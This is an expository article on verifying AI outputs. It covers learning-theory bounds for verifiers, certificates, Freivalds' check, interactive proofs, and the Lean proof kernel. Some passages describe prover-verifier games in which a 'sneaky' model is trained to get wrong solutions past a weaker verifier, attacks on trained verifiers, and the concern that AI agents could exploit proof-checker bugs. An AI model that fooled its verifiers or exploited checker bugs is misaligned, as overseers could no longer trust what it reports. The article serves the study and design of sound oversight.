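$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

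With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, 199 examples are enough for 1,000 candidates and 337 are enough for a million.

The logarithm matters because realistic classes are enormous. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, point out that if a network has $N$ parameters of 32 bits each, the logarithm of the number of possible networks is at most $32N$. For a billion parameters, that is 32 billion, whereas the number of possible networks has more than nine billion digits.

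A simple verifier's guarantee covers only the distribution that supplied its training examples. Balcan and colleagues describe how a language model can leave that distribution without being adversarial. When the verifier reports a fault in, for example, step five, the model replaces that step and tries again until a chain passes. Because the model revises its chains in response to the verifier's feedback, they no longer come from the original distribution.

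### Rejecting every faulty chain

A trustable verifier must reject every faulty chain on most problems, however the chain was produced. The problems still come from a fixed distribution. The verifier must also accept correct chains, and how hard it is to learn depends on how many correct chains each problem has.

Suppose each problem has only a few correct solutions and the training data include all of them. The learner can then make its own faulty examples. It combines the correct solutions to a problem into a tree that branches where they diverge, and labels a step wrong if it leaves the tree. Every faulty chain leaves the tree somewhere, so a candidate that would accept a faulty chain for this problem accepts one of these wrong steps, and the learner discards that candidate. The learner can thus use one training problem to test a candidate against every possible chain for that problem.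 The earlier proof still works if we count problems instead of chains, and it gives the same bound. For 1,000 candidates, 199 problems are enough.

Learning is this easy only under strict conditions. A valid proof missing from the supplied solutions counts as faulty. The learner also has to list every wrong step, which is easy for moves in a puzzle but infeasible for sentences. If a step is 20 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{94}$ possible next steps.

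If a problem has exactly one correct solution, a verifier that is never fooled can also be used to find it. With 50 possible moves at each of 20 steps, someone could try moves at each step until the verifier accepts one, and reach the solution after at most 1,000 checks.

Most useful tasks have too many correct solutions to list, if only because people can word the same proof in millions of ways. Suppose the learner sees one random correct chain for each training problem and no faulty ones. It can keep every candidate verifier that accepts all the examples, and accept a new chain only if all the remaining candidates accept it. The perfect verifier $h^*$ always remains, so the combined verifier never accepts a chain that $h^*$ rejects.

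This soundness holds on every problem, even before the learner has seen any examples. What the examples improve is completeness, by removing candidates that reject good work. The proof has to consider which whole set of candidates remains, because any member can block a correct chain. There are $2^{|H|}$ possible sets, and the logarithm of that number is proportional to $|H|$. To accept at least a share $1-\eta$ of the correct chains on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of problems, it is enough to have

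$$m \ge \frac{1}{\eta\,\varepsilon}\left(|H|\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ at 5% and $\eta$ at 10%, the bounds give these numbers:

| Candidates | Examples for a simple verifier | Problems for a trustable one, with all solutions supplied | Problems for a trustable one, with one random solution each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 120 | 120 | about 3,400 |
| 1,000 | 199 | 199 | about 139,000 |
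| 1,000,000 | 337 | 337 | about 139 million |

A learner can feasibly choose among twenty language models either way, but not among all the settings of a large network if the resources it needs grow in proportion to $|H|$.

### One faulty group in a thousand

These numbers of examples are sufficient, but a better learner might need fewer for some classes. Balcan and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid the linear growth for every class. Their proof uses a class like the following one.

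Suppose we divide all possible chains for a single problem into 1,000 equal groups, and exactly one group is faulty. The class has 1,000 candidate verifiers, each of which rejects a different group and accepts everything else. A correct example shows that its own group is not faulty, but not which of the other groups is.

A verifier that never risks accepting a faulty chain can accept only groups that an example has cleared, until a single uncleared group remains. Clearing half of the groups takes about 693 random examples on average. Clearing 950 takes about 3,000, because later examples mostly come from groups that are already cleared. Allowing some risk doesn't help much. With 250 examples or fewer, any verifier that accepts half of the correct chains has at least a one-in-three chance of also accepting faulty ones.

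A simple verifier for the same class needs only 59 labelled examples to reach an error rate of 5% with 95% confidence, however many groups there are. If faulty chains make up more than 5% of the distribution, 59 examples will probably include one, and that example identifies the faulty group. If they are rarer, a verifier that accepts everything is already accurate enough.

This comparison favours the simple verifier because its learner sees faulty chains. But even if the learner of the never-fooled verifier could ask the expert about any chain, each answer of "correct" would clear only one group, so finding the faulty one could take 999 questions. Learning this verifier is harder mainly because the learner must rule out a fault that could be anywhere.

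Producing one correct solution to this problem is much easier than verifying all of them, since a generator can just repeat the first example. More generally, Joshi and colleagues prove that if there are $N$ possible definitions of a correct answer, a system can learn to answer nearly as well as its teacher on average from a number of examples that grows with $\log N$, no matter how many correct answers each question has. Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, reduce this to $\log N/\log k$ when the system may give $k$ answers and only the best one counts, though somebody then has to recognise the best one. Under these conditions, checking answers is harder to learn than producing them, contrary to the common intuition that checking is easier.

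### When soundness is cheap

The number of candidate verifiers doesn't alone determine how many examples a learner needs. Suppose there are 30 possible rules of inference, some valid and some not, and one candidate verifier for each subset of rules. That makes more than a billion candidates. The learner can accept a proof exactly when every rule the proof uses has appeared in a correct example. It will then never accept an invalid rule, and the number of examples it needs grows with the number of rules rather than the number of candidates.

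If a proof is correct, then every rule it uses is valid, and so is every other proof built from only those rules. The technical condition is that the class of candidate verifiers is "intersection-closed", meaning that for any two verifiers in the class, it also contains the one that accepts exactly what both accept. Puzzles such as ferrying a fox, a chicken and some corn across a river can meet this condition too, because the learner can keep a list of moves it knows are legal.

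Learning a sound verifier should therefore be easiest where people build correct work from a small set of reusable steps. It is harder where harmless parts can combine into something harmful, as in software, because approving each part is then only weak evidence that the whole is safe.

### When the generator reacts to the verifier

*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that chains come from a fixed distribution. Chains arrive one at a time, and a generator may choose each one based on the verifier's earlier verdicts. After each verdict, an expert reveals the correct answer and the verifier updates. The verifier's score is now its total number of mistakes over the sequence. Missing the first fault in a chain counts as a false acceptance, and reporting a fault too early counts as a false rejection.

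If both kinds of mistake are allowed, the verifier can follow the majority of the remaining candidates. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of them were wrong too, and it discards those. A class of 1,000 candidates can shrink by half only nine times before only the perfect verifier remains, so the majority rule makes at most nine mistakes. In general, it makes at most $\log_2|H|$ mistakes on a class $H$.

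A verifier that must never falsely accept has to reject whenever any remaining candidate rejects. Each false rejection may then eliminate only one candidate, so the verifier can make up to $|H|-1$ mistakes. The class with one faulty group reaches this limit, because an adversary can present a chain from each of the 999 correct groups and the verifier will wrongly reject them all.

If the verifier may make a single false acceptance, it can accept everything until the expert reports a fault. That fault identifies the faulty group, so the verifier makes one mistake in total instead of 999. Other classes gain less, but still a lot. For any class of 1,000 candidates, the best learner makes at most 999 mistakes if it may make no false acceptances, 44 if it may make one, 18 if two and 12 if three. Some infinite classes require more false acceptances. In one geometrical example with $d$ dimensions,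 a verifier can go on making false rejections forever unless it may make at least $d-1$ false acceptances.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the example with 1,000 groups, ruling out the false acceptance makes sense only if it would do more harm than 999 false rejections. That is unlikely for a homework hint, but quite possible for a command that could erase a hospital's records. The exchange also depends on the expert noticing the false acceptance, because the verifier can't learn from a wrong chain if nobody discovers that it was wrong.

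Current verifiers often err towards accepting too much. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that the public tests for programming tasks caught 82–91% of wrong programs, but a language model checking its own answers to olympiad problems caught only 9–13% of wrong ones. Most of the model's rejections were justified, so they were informative, unlike its acceptances. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) argues that verifiers should instead err towards rejecting too much when a system can generate many candidate solutions.

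### Making a weak generator stronger

A verifier that checks individual steps can also help produce correct work. Suppose that whenever a generator's steps so far are correct, its next step is correct with probability at least $\alpha$. Its chance of completing $L$ correct steps unaided may be as low as $\alpha^L$, which is about one in a million when $\alpha = 1/2$ and $L = 20$.

If a perfect verifier checks each proposed step and the generator tries again whenever a step is wrong, the generator needs two attempts per step on average, or 40 for the whole chain. If the system gives up after 16 failed attempts at any one step, it will still finish about 99.97% of the time.

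Balcan and colleagues prove a version of this for learned verifiers. The generator can be a team, and at each step only one member needs a reasonable chance of being right, so one might handle the calculus and another the geometry. The combined system returns either a complete chain or "I don't know". It can return a wrong chain only if the verifier wrongly accepts a step, while wrongly rejecting steps can lead it to return "I don't know".

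In one class, a verifier allowed only one false acceptance might make up to 70 false rejections while it learns. If training brings the combined error rate down to 5%, the theorem limits wrong chains to about 0.07% of problems. Nearly all the remaining errors are false rejections.

Soundness matters more in a chain of steps than in a single check because errors accumulate. With the earlier example of a verifier that accepts 1% of wrong outputs, and a generator that is right one time in ten, about 91% of accepted steps are right. If errors at different steps are independent, only about 16% of 20-step chains will contain no errors.

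The theorem avoids the requirement proportional to $|H|$ because its guarantee is weaker, covering only new problems from the same distribution and the same generator used to train the verifier. Unless the verifier is perfectly sound, it may still accept faulty chains that this generator rarely produces. The guarantee no longer holds if developers replace the generator or train it further against the verifier.

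The method also can't undo a step once the verifier has accepted it, so one false acceptance can leave the generator stuck. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* reports that letting a system erase its last few tokens and try again improved accuracy and efficiency. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) studies this kind of backtracking when the verifier makes errors.

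### Why recordings can be poor training data

Recordings of a generator working with an expert who never rejects a correct step don't show what the generator does after a correct step is rejected. A verifier trained on these recordings will sometimes reject a correct step, and the generator may then propose steps unlike anything in the training data.

Balcan and colleagues construct a case where this causes serious harm. After an unfair rejection, their generator proposes one wrong step half the time. That step almost never appears in the recordings, where it is hidden among a huge number of correct ones. A verifier that rejects unfamiliar steps will reject many correct ones, but a verifier that accepts them will also accept the wrong one.

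The class also contains $n$ other steps whose correctness the verifier must learn. After $m$ recordings, the verifier either rejects a correct step in at least 4.7% of its sessions with the generator or has a false-acceptance rate at least proportional to $n/m$. Training on chains shaped by the verifier's own verdicts lowers the false-acceptance rate to roughly $1/m$, with a false-rejection rate of roughly $n/m$. The generator is contrived, so the theorem shows that recordings can fail, but not how often they do.

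Interactive training doesn't always need a live expert. If each problem has only a few correct solutions and the developers have them all, a program can label any proposed step by checking whether it continues one of them. The data are still recordings of correct work, but the verifier's mistakes now affect which steps it is trained on.

### When the assumptions fail

Unanimous agreement guarantees soundness only if a perfect verifier is among the candidates. Otherwise, all of them may accept the same wrong output, as language models trained on similar text easily could. A larger class is more likely to contain a perfect verifier, but learning from it also takes more resources, possibly in proportion to $|H|$.

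The 2025 paper by Balcan and colleagues has a weaker result for classes with no perfect verifier. It applies to simple verifiers, and to trustable ones when the data include every correct solution. The learner can get within $\varepsilon$ of the best candidate's error rate, using a number of examples that grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. For 1,000 candidates at the 5% levels used above, the proof requires about 8,500 examples instead of 199. If the best candidate is wrong 10% of the time, the learner may be wrong 15% of the time. The paper has no such result for problems with many correct solutions when the data include only one of them.

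The expert's labels also have to be correct, and there are many of them. If the learner discards every candidate that disagrees with a label, it permanently loses $h^*$ when the expert approves one faulty chain. For a verifier that may make 71 mistakes in total, a target of 5% error and 99% confidence, the training procedure in *Verify to Amplify* starts with about 11,400 problems. If the chains have 20 steps and half of the proposals are correct, each problem could require up to 320 labels. Correct labels are missing for work that experts can't judge reliably. Balcan and colleagues leave open how to handle noisy experts and imperfect classes, and note that their algorithms may take too much computing time to be practical.

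The theory also assumes that an expert can judge each step from the problem and the steps before it. This assumption fits algebra better than a research plan, where an early mistake may not become apparent for months. A chain in which every step is valid can also fail to solve the problem, for example by listing true but irrelevant facts. The result about weak generators excludes such chains by requiring that every correct partial chain can still be completed. To label a partial chain correct, the expert must then judge both whether its last step follows and whether the chain can still be completed, and the second judgment is often much harder.

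## Can the AI supply evidence that a simple verifier can check?

A builder who can neither write nor learn a rule for judging outputs on their own may still be able to write one for outputs that come with evidence. For example, the factors 13 and 17 are evidence that 221 is not prime. The generator then does any searching for evidence, and the verifier becomes simple enough for a person to prove it sound.

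Amit and colleagues use an even simpler example. Suppose a model reports that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, the largest whole number that divides both, is 53. The verifier needs three small calculations:

$$212 = 4\times 53,\qquad 159 = 3\times 53,\qquad 212-159 = 53 .$$

The divisions show that 53 divides both numbers. The subtraction shows that nothing larger does, because any number that divides both also divides their difference, which is 53. This proof doesn't depend on the model, so it holds whoever produced the answer.

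For other pairs of numbers a single subtraction may not be enough. In general the certificate is a pair of whole numbers $z_0$ and $z_1$, and the verifier accepts $y$ as the greatest common divisor of $x_0$ and $x_1$ if $y$ divides both and

$$z_0x_0+z_1x_1=y .$$

Here $z_0=1$ and $z_1=-1$. The extended Euclidean algorithm finds such a pair for any two positive integers, so the verifier is complete. It is also perfectly sound. If the model had answered 51, the division check would fail. If it had answered 1, both divisions would succeed, but no certificate could exist, because 212 and 159 are multiples of 53 and so is any sum of their multiples.

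### Programs that show their work

Computer scientists first developed this idea to deal with bugs in ordinary software. In 1989 Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed program checkers, which receive a program $P$ and an input $x$ and may also run $P$ on other inputs. The checker very probably accepts if $P$ is correct on every input, and very probably reports a bug if $P$ gives a wrong answer on $x$. Blum and Kannan also required the checker to take less time than solving the problem, not counting the time spent running $P$. This stops a builder from using a second program for the same problem as the checker, since it might have the same bugs.

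Program checking assumes that $P$ is a fixed function, which gives the same answer to a question regardless of earlier questions. An ordinary sorting program does this, but a language model with the earlier questions in its context can adapt each answer to them. A verifier for such a model must be sound against provers that adapt.

A certificate avoids this problem because the verifier can check it without asking any questions. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) describes certifying algorithms, which produce a certificate with every output. A separate checker reads the input, the output and the certificate. The user has to trust the checker instead of the algorithm, which may be long and intricate, so the framework uses formal methods to prove that the checkers are correct and always finish.

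Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, applies the same division of labour to a program's behaviour. The supplier attaches a formal proof that the program obeys the recipient's safety rules, for example that it never reads memory outside its own area. The recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The proof covers every input, which testing could not do. But it covers only the stated rules, so a program with a valid proof can still give wrong answers. Shu and colleagues mention a 2024 proposal by Kamran, Devanbu and Stanford to have language models attach such safety proofs to the code they suggest.

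### Checking a matrix product

Sometimes a verifier can check an answer cheaply without any certificate, provided it can make random choices. Suppose a generator multiplies two matrices $A$ and $B$, which are square grids of numbers with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, and returns the product $C$. Recalculating $C$ by the method taught in schools takes $n^3$ multiplications. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much faster check:

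1. After receiving $C$, choose a list $r$ of $n$ random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Multiply $B$ by $r$, then multiply $A$ by the result, to get $A(Br)$.
3. Multiply $C$ by $r$ to get $Cr$.
4. Accept this round if the two lists are the same.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes about $n^2$ steps, and each round does this three times. A correct product always passes, since $A(Br)$ and $(AB)r$ are equal.

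If $C$ is wrong, $AB-C$ has a nonzero entry $d$ in some column $j$. If $r_j$ changes from 0 to 1 and the rest of $r$ stays the same, the entry of $(AB-C)r$ in the same row as $d$ changes by $d$. That entry can be zero for at most one of the two values of $r_j$, so the check misses the error with probability at most 1/2.

For example, take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix},$$

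where the 51 should be 50. With $r=(1,1)$ the verifier gets $A(Br)=(41,93)$ and $Cr=(41,94)$, so it rejects. With $r=(1,0)$ it gets $(19,43)$ both times and misses the error. The generator must therefore not learn $r$ before it commits to $C$, or it could confine its errors to columns where $r$ is 0.

After 20 rounds with fresh random lists, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most $2^{-20}$, or one in 1,048,576. These rounds are independent, unlike repeated readings by a language model with a fixed blind spot, which can miss the same error every time. For matrices with 10,000 rows, 20 rounds take about 6 billion steps, compared with a trillion for the school method of multiplying them.

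Faster multiplication methods exist, but their speed has a limit. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) reports on an AI-generated proof that OpenAI released in November. The proof shows that multiplying very large $n \times n$ matrices takes about $n^{2.25}$ arithmetic operations and that no method can achieve a smaller power of $n$. The exponent is defined by counting operations on whole matrix entries, such as adding or multiplying two of them, so the lower bound doesn't by itself rule out a faster method that manipulates the entries' binary digits.

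### Proof by conversation

Verifiers can check more kinds of claim if they can also ask the prover questions. In an interactive proof, an untrusted prover answers questions from a verifier that has limited computing power and chooses some of its questions at random.

Two networks are different if no renaming of the points in one turns it into the other. If they are the same, a prover can show this by supplying the renaming. Nobody knows an equally short proof that works for every pair of different networks, but Shu and colleagues describe a conversation that can convince a verifier that any such pair is different. The verifier secretly picks one of the two networks, renames its points at random, and asks the prover which one it started from. If the networks are different, a sufficiently powerful prover can always tell. If they are the same, the renamed network is equally likely to have come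 from either, so even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. The chance of guessing right in all of 24 rounds is one in about 16.8 million.

The sumcheck protocol, which is part of many larger proofs, lets a verifier confirm a sum that has too many terms to add up. Suppose $g$ is a polynomial in $m$ variables, with degree at most $d$ in each, and all calculations are modulo a large prime $p$. The prover claims that the values of $g$ at all $2^m$ combinations of zeros and ones add up to $H$.

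1. The prover sends a polynomial $g_1$ in one variable. An honest prover calculates it by leaving the first variable open and summing over the others.
2. The verifier checks that $g_1(0)+g_1(1)=H$ and picks a random number $r_1$. The prover must now show that the sum with the first variable set to $r_1$ equals $g_1(r_1)$.
3. They repeat this for each remaining variable. At the end there is nothing left to sum, and the verifier calculates $g(r_1,\dots,r_m)$ once.

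If $H$ is wrong, the true $g_1$ would fail the verifier's check, so the prover has to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at at most $d$ points, so a random $r_1$ turns the false claim into a true one with probability at most $d/p$. Over the whole conversation, the probability of false acceptance is at most $md/p$. In the version that Shu and colleagues use, $m$ is at most 400, $d$ is at most 5 and $p=2^{61}-1$, so this probability is below $2^{-50}$, even though the sum can have $2^{400}$ terms. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) formalises the protocol in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

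Adi Shamir proved around 1990 that interactive proofs cover every yes-or-no problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though the prover may need to do an infeasible amount of computation. With two provers that cannot communicate during the questioning, the verifier can check their answers against each other. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) explains that this lets a verifier with ordinary resources check exponentially long computations. A related result shows how to rewrite any proof so that a verifier can check it by reading a small random sample of its bits.

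A conversation convinces only the verifier that took part, because anyone could write a fake transcript with the right answers filled in. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) mentions the usual remedy, the Fiat–Shamir method. The prover computes the verifier's "random" questions by applying a hash function to its own earlier messages, and publishes the whole exchange as one certificate. This weakens soundness, because a prover with unlimited computing power could keep trying different messages until it got questions that suited it. The guarantee therefore depends on assumptions about what is hard to compute.

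*Sable* (2026) uses sumcheck to let a verifier confirm that a particular model, with particular weights (the numbers set by training), produced a given text under stated settings. The verifier rejects a proof made with other weights before doing any heavy computation. This would expose a company that charged for a large model but used a small one. A wrong answer would still pass, because the specification requires only that the model ran as stated.

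### Models that prove their answers

A language model can learn to act as the prover in these protocols. Amit and colleagues trained small models, with 6.3 million parameters, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000 and supply the certificate described above. They taught models to produce certificates in three different ways and compared them with a model trained only to give answers.

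| Training | Correct answers | Answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none attempted |
| Examples of valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Examples, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Examples that include steps of Euclid's algorithm | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Accuracy fell by about one percentage point, and the loss in completeness was larger. Because the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, the difference between the two columns is the share of answers that were correct but unproved. That share fell from 38.5% to 2.6% when the examples included intermediate steps. Training with rewards took more than a month on a single graphics processor. The models proved more answers than they could have by only repeating the number of steps in their examples. Each task needs its own verifier and, in these experiments, its own model.

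Current language models can follow far more complicated protocols, though not reliably. Shu and colleagues gave ten models 100 tasks, each with a true claim to prove within ten minutes and in one attempt. In 36 tasks the model had to submit a single certificate, in 40 it had to hold a conversation of the kind described above, and in 24 it had to use existing formal verification tools. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 62 tasks, Claude 5 Opus 59 and Kimi K3 22. Sol completed 24 of the 40 conversation tasks, and the other models completed between 3 and 18. The test did not include GPT-6 Astra, the best model in the comparison by Yin and colleagues.

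Many failures came from practical mistakes in carrying out the protocol, such as sending a malformed message or losing track of the exchange. These mistakes occurred in 43.8% of Sol's failed conversations. Mathematical insight also mattered. GPT-5.6 Terra completed 9 of the 40 conversations unaided and 22 when the researchers explained how they had built each problem and suggested a strategy. Both models also depended on writing and running code. Without tools, Sol's score on 18 certificate tasks fell from 12 to 2.

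These failures are the prover's and don't weaken the verifier. An agent that muddles its proof loses credit for a true claim, but the soundness proofs still limit any agent's ability to get a false claim accepted. The soundness proofs don't rule out bugs in the verifiers' code, and the researchers tested that code with deliberately invalid proofs. The problems had hidden structure that made them solvable in ten minutes, so the scores don't measure how often agents could prove claims that arise naturally.

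### When the verifier is trained too

All the verifiers above follow rules that people wrote and proved sound. For a task without such a rule, developers can train a verifier and a prover together. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sets up this training as a game. The verifier earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover earns one when the verifier answers "yes", even if the correct answer is "no". In one task, the question was whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the most convincing spot, and the verifier learned to check whether there was a blue plus sign there.

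The order of moves determines whether the game produces a useful verifier. If the prover has to choose its strategy first, it does best by sending messages that carry no information, because the verifier could otherwise learn to tell its true claims from its false ones. If the verifier already knows the problem when it chooses, it can always give that problem's answer. If both choose at once, they can get stuck with a verifier that ignores the prover. But if the verifier commits to a strategy before seeing the problem and the prover then responds, the game's equilibria, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy, are exactly the sound and complete protocols. This order matches the definition of a verifier, which has to be fixed before the outputs arrive.

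Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, show that this correspondence can fail without restrictive assumptions about the players' strategies. They restore it with a game that allows several rounds of messages and scores both players on the verifier's worst case instead of its average. However, training may not reach an equilibrium of this game, because it uses a limited set of examples that can miss the worst case and adjusts the players in small steps that may settle somewhere else.

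Hammond and Adam-Day tested the idea on Python programs, half of which contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. After training, the best protocols improved the verifier's accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. The researchers also ran the verifier ten times on each program and counted the programs it got wrong every time. Most protocols reduced this number, but none reduced it to zero. The researchers warn that the method in its current form does not guarantee safety, and that it trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

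In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) wanted solutions that people could also check. They first trained a model on school mathematics problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. The model became accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unreadable. Contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less accurate.

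The researchers then trained a small verifier against a larger model that played two roles. The model earned rewards for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and with wrong ones in the sneaky role. Over several rounds, the contractors judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately. The sneaky solutions became harder for them to catch, although that part of the human study had design flaws.

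To test soundness, Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky models to attack the finished verifiers. Verifiers trained with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round. After the initial round, no attack beat verifiers trained with a hundredth of the prover's computing power within a limit of 8,000 training steps. Successful attacks thus became harder to train, but they might still succeed with more steps or a different method. The researchers acknowledge that they have no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky model of the same kind. Their training method also needs problems with known answers.

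Making the solutions checkable also lowered accuracy, an effect the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the model trained for checkable solutions got about 60% of the problems right, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be correct. This drop is much larger than the one-point loss in the divisor experiment, where the model only had to add two numbers to its answer.

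Kim and Lee try to avoid the loss of accuracy that comes from training one prover to be both correct and easy to check. They split the prover in two: a solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer. With small models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, the solver and translator together 56.9%, and a single prover trained in the older way 22.3%. The single prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the difference. The experiment shows that a translator can keep the solver's answers, but Kim and Lee did not test the translations on people, so it remains unclear how much easier they are to check.

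| Verifier | How people know it is sound | Limit on false acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest common divisor | Proof that covers every prover | 0 |
| Freivalds' check, 20 rounds | Proof that covers every prover | about 1 in a million |
| Different networks, 24 rounds | Proof that covers every prover | about 1 in 16.8 million |
| Published proofs made with Fiat–Shamir | Proof that covers provers with limited computing power | Very small if the assumptions hold |
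| Trained verifiers in prover-verifier games | Attacks and test sets | None proved |

### Which tasks have certificates

A claim that something exists often has a short certificate, because the prover can produce the thing. Some claims that nothing better exists also have short certificates. Suppose a model reports that a road network can carry at most 400 lorries an hour from a port to a city. It can supply a plan that carries 400, together with a set of roads whose total capacity is 400 and which includes at least one road on every route. The plan proves that the network can carry 400, and it can't carry more because every lorry must use one of those roads. Every network of this kind has a bottleneck whose capacity equals the most the network can carry.

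| Claim | Short certificate | Interactive proof |
|---|---|---|
| A road network carries 400 lorries an hour and no more | A plan and a bottleneck | Not needed |
| A social network contains 300 mutual friends | Their names | Not needed |
| It contains no such group | None known that always works | Yes, but the prover's work may be enormous |
| Two networks are different under every renaming | None known that always works | Yes |
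| A player can force a win in a long logical game | None known that always works | Yes, but the prover's work may be enormous |
| A program runs forever | Impossible for some programs | Impossible in general |

Certificates can also cover results learned from data. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) considers algorithms that learn by querying averages, such as the share of older patients who recovered, and that tolerate small errors in them. The certificate records every query and answer. The verifier checks the recorded answers against estimates from its own data, then confirms that they lead the algorithm to the reported result. The prover had to make its queries in sequence because each depended on earlier answers, but the verifier has the full list and can check them all at once. The guarantee is probabilistic because either party's data might be unrepresentative.

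Tasks that depend on human judgement are harder to verify this way, because interactive proofs normally need a computation that someone has written out in full. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, treat the human expert as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. The verifier must confirm the result of a computation that would consult the expert thousands of times, while asking only a few of those questions itself. Earlier work by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan shows that this is impossible in general, because if the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer.

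Chen and colleagues prove that a verifier can check a result that depends on an expert's answers without putting every question to the expert, provided the result is robust, meaning that changing a small share $\varepsilon$ of the answers would not alter it. The prover first commits to all the questions and answers, and the verifier then checks a random sample of them with the expert. The verifier must also confirm that the prover asked the right questions, since later questions may depend on earlier answers. In one protocol, the verifier asks the expert a number of questions proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, however many the full computation would need. That protocol is sound only against provers with limited computing power, but others in the paper are sound against every prover.

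Robustness is a demanding condition. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If the contract has 1,000 clauses, the verdict "every clause is correct" isn't robust, because changing a single answer changes it. To make results more robust, they suggest asking several people about each clause and taking the majority view. That reduces honest mistakes, but with three people per clause, changing two of the 3,000 answers could still reverse the verdict. A finding that at least 80% of the clauses are clear, when 95% are, would still hold if 1% of the answers changed. But spot checks can't establish the stricter verdict, which a client needs if one bad clause could lose them a lawsuit.

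## Can a proof checker withstand an AI that finds its bugs?

The verifiers for greatest common divisors and matrix products each handle one kind of claim. A proof checker handles any claim that can be stated and proved in its formal language, which makes a formal proof the most versatile certificate. Attacks on proof checkers are also unusually well documented in public. In 2026, people used capable AI models to look for bugs in Lean's checker, and Lean's developers published many of the findings.

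### A small kernel inside a large program

In Lean, a proof is an expression, and the statement it proves is the expression's type. For example, a proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof that "A and B" implies "B and A" is a function that takes such a pair and returns it in reverse order. The checker confirms that the function turns every pair of type "A and B" into a pair of type "B and A".

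In Lean, "False" is a type with no members, so no correct expression can have that type. If a bug makes the checker accept an expression of type "False", Lean's rules can turn that expression into a proof of any statement. A single bug of this kind can therefore get any false statement accepted, whereas a flaw in most verifiers gets only some wrong outputs accepted.

People rarely write these expressions by hand. They write short commands, which a large part of Lean called the elaborator expands into full expressions. The search for a proof can use any method, including a language model's guesses, because the kernel must check the result before it counts as a proof. A faulty search program can waste time, but it can't make a correct kernel accept a wrong proof.

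This division makes soundness look attainable. The kernel is small enough for experts to study closely, and if it follows a consistent set of rules, no prover, however clever, can get False accepted. But the trusted base also includes the compiler that turned the kernel into machine code and the computer that runs it.

Logicians have good reasons to accept the rules of Lean's logic. Earlier work proved that this logic is consistent exactly when an extension of ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, is consistent. The extension adds infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) builds on this work and shows that Lean and the extended set theory also prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers.

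The kernel's code can still contain bugs, because programmers make mistakes. For a long time such bugs seemed rare. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel of Lean 3, the previous version, during its entire release history. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that the arrangement worked well for many years, but that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs and began to write more and larger Lean proofs. Some people then wondered whether an AI agent might find it easier to exploit a bug than to prove a hard theorem.

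### Four levels of checking

In the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's developers distinguish honest proofs from malicious ones. The author of an honest proof is trying to prove the theorem but may make mistakes. A malicious proof contains code designed to mislead the user, exploit a bug or take over the computer. The developers treat AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. This is a precaution, not a claim about the AI's intent, because the user can't tell from the outside which kind of proof it is.

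| Check | What it adds | What the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Blue double check marks in the editor | Catches unfinished proofs of the current theorem and honest bugs in proof-search commands | The imported libraries and all their assumptions |
| Printing the list of axioms | Catches gaps and extra assumptions anywhere in the material the proof uses | The honesty of the libraries' authors |
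| Replaying the stored proof with lean4checker | Catches theorems that entered Lean's records without passing the kernel | The format of the stored files, and the computer that built them |
| Running comparator | Guards against code that attacks the computer or changes what the statement means | Lean's logic and kernel, comparator itself, its sandbox, and the user's own statement of the theorem |

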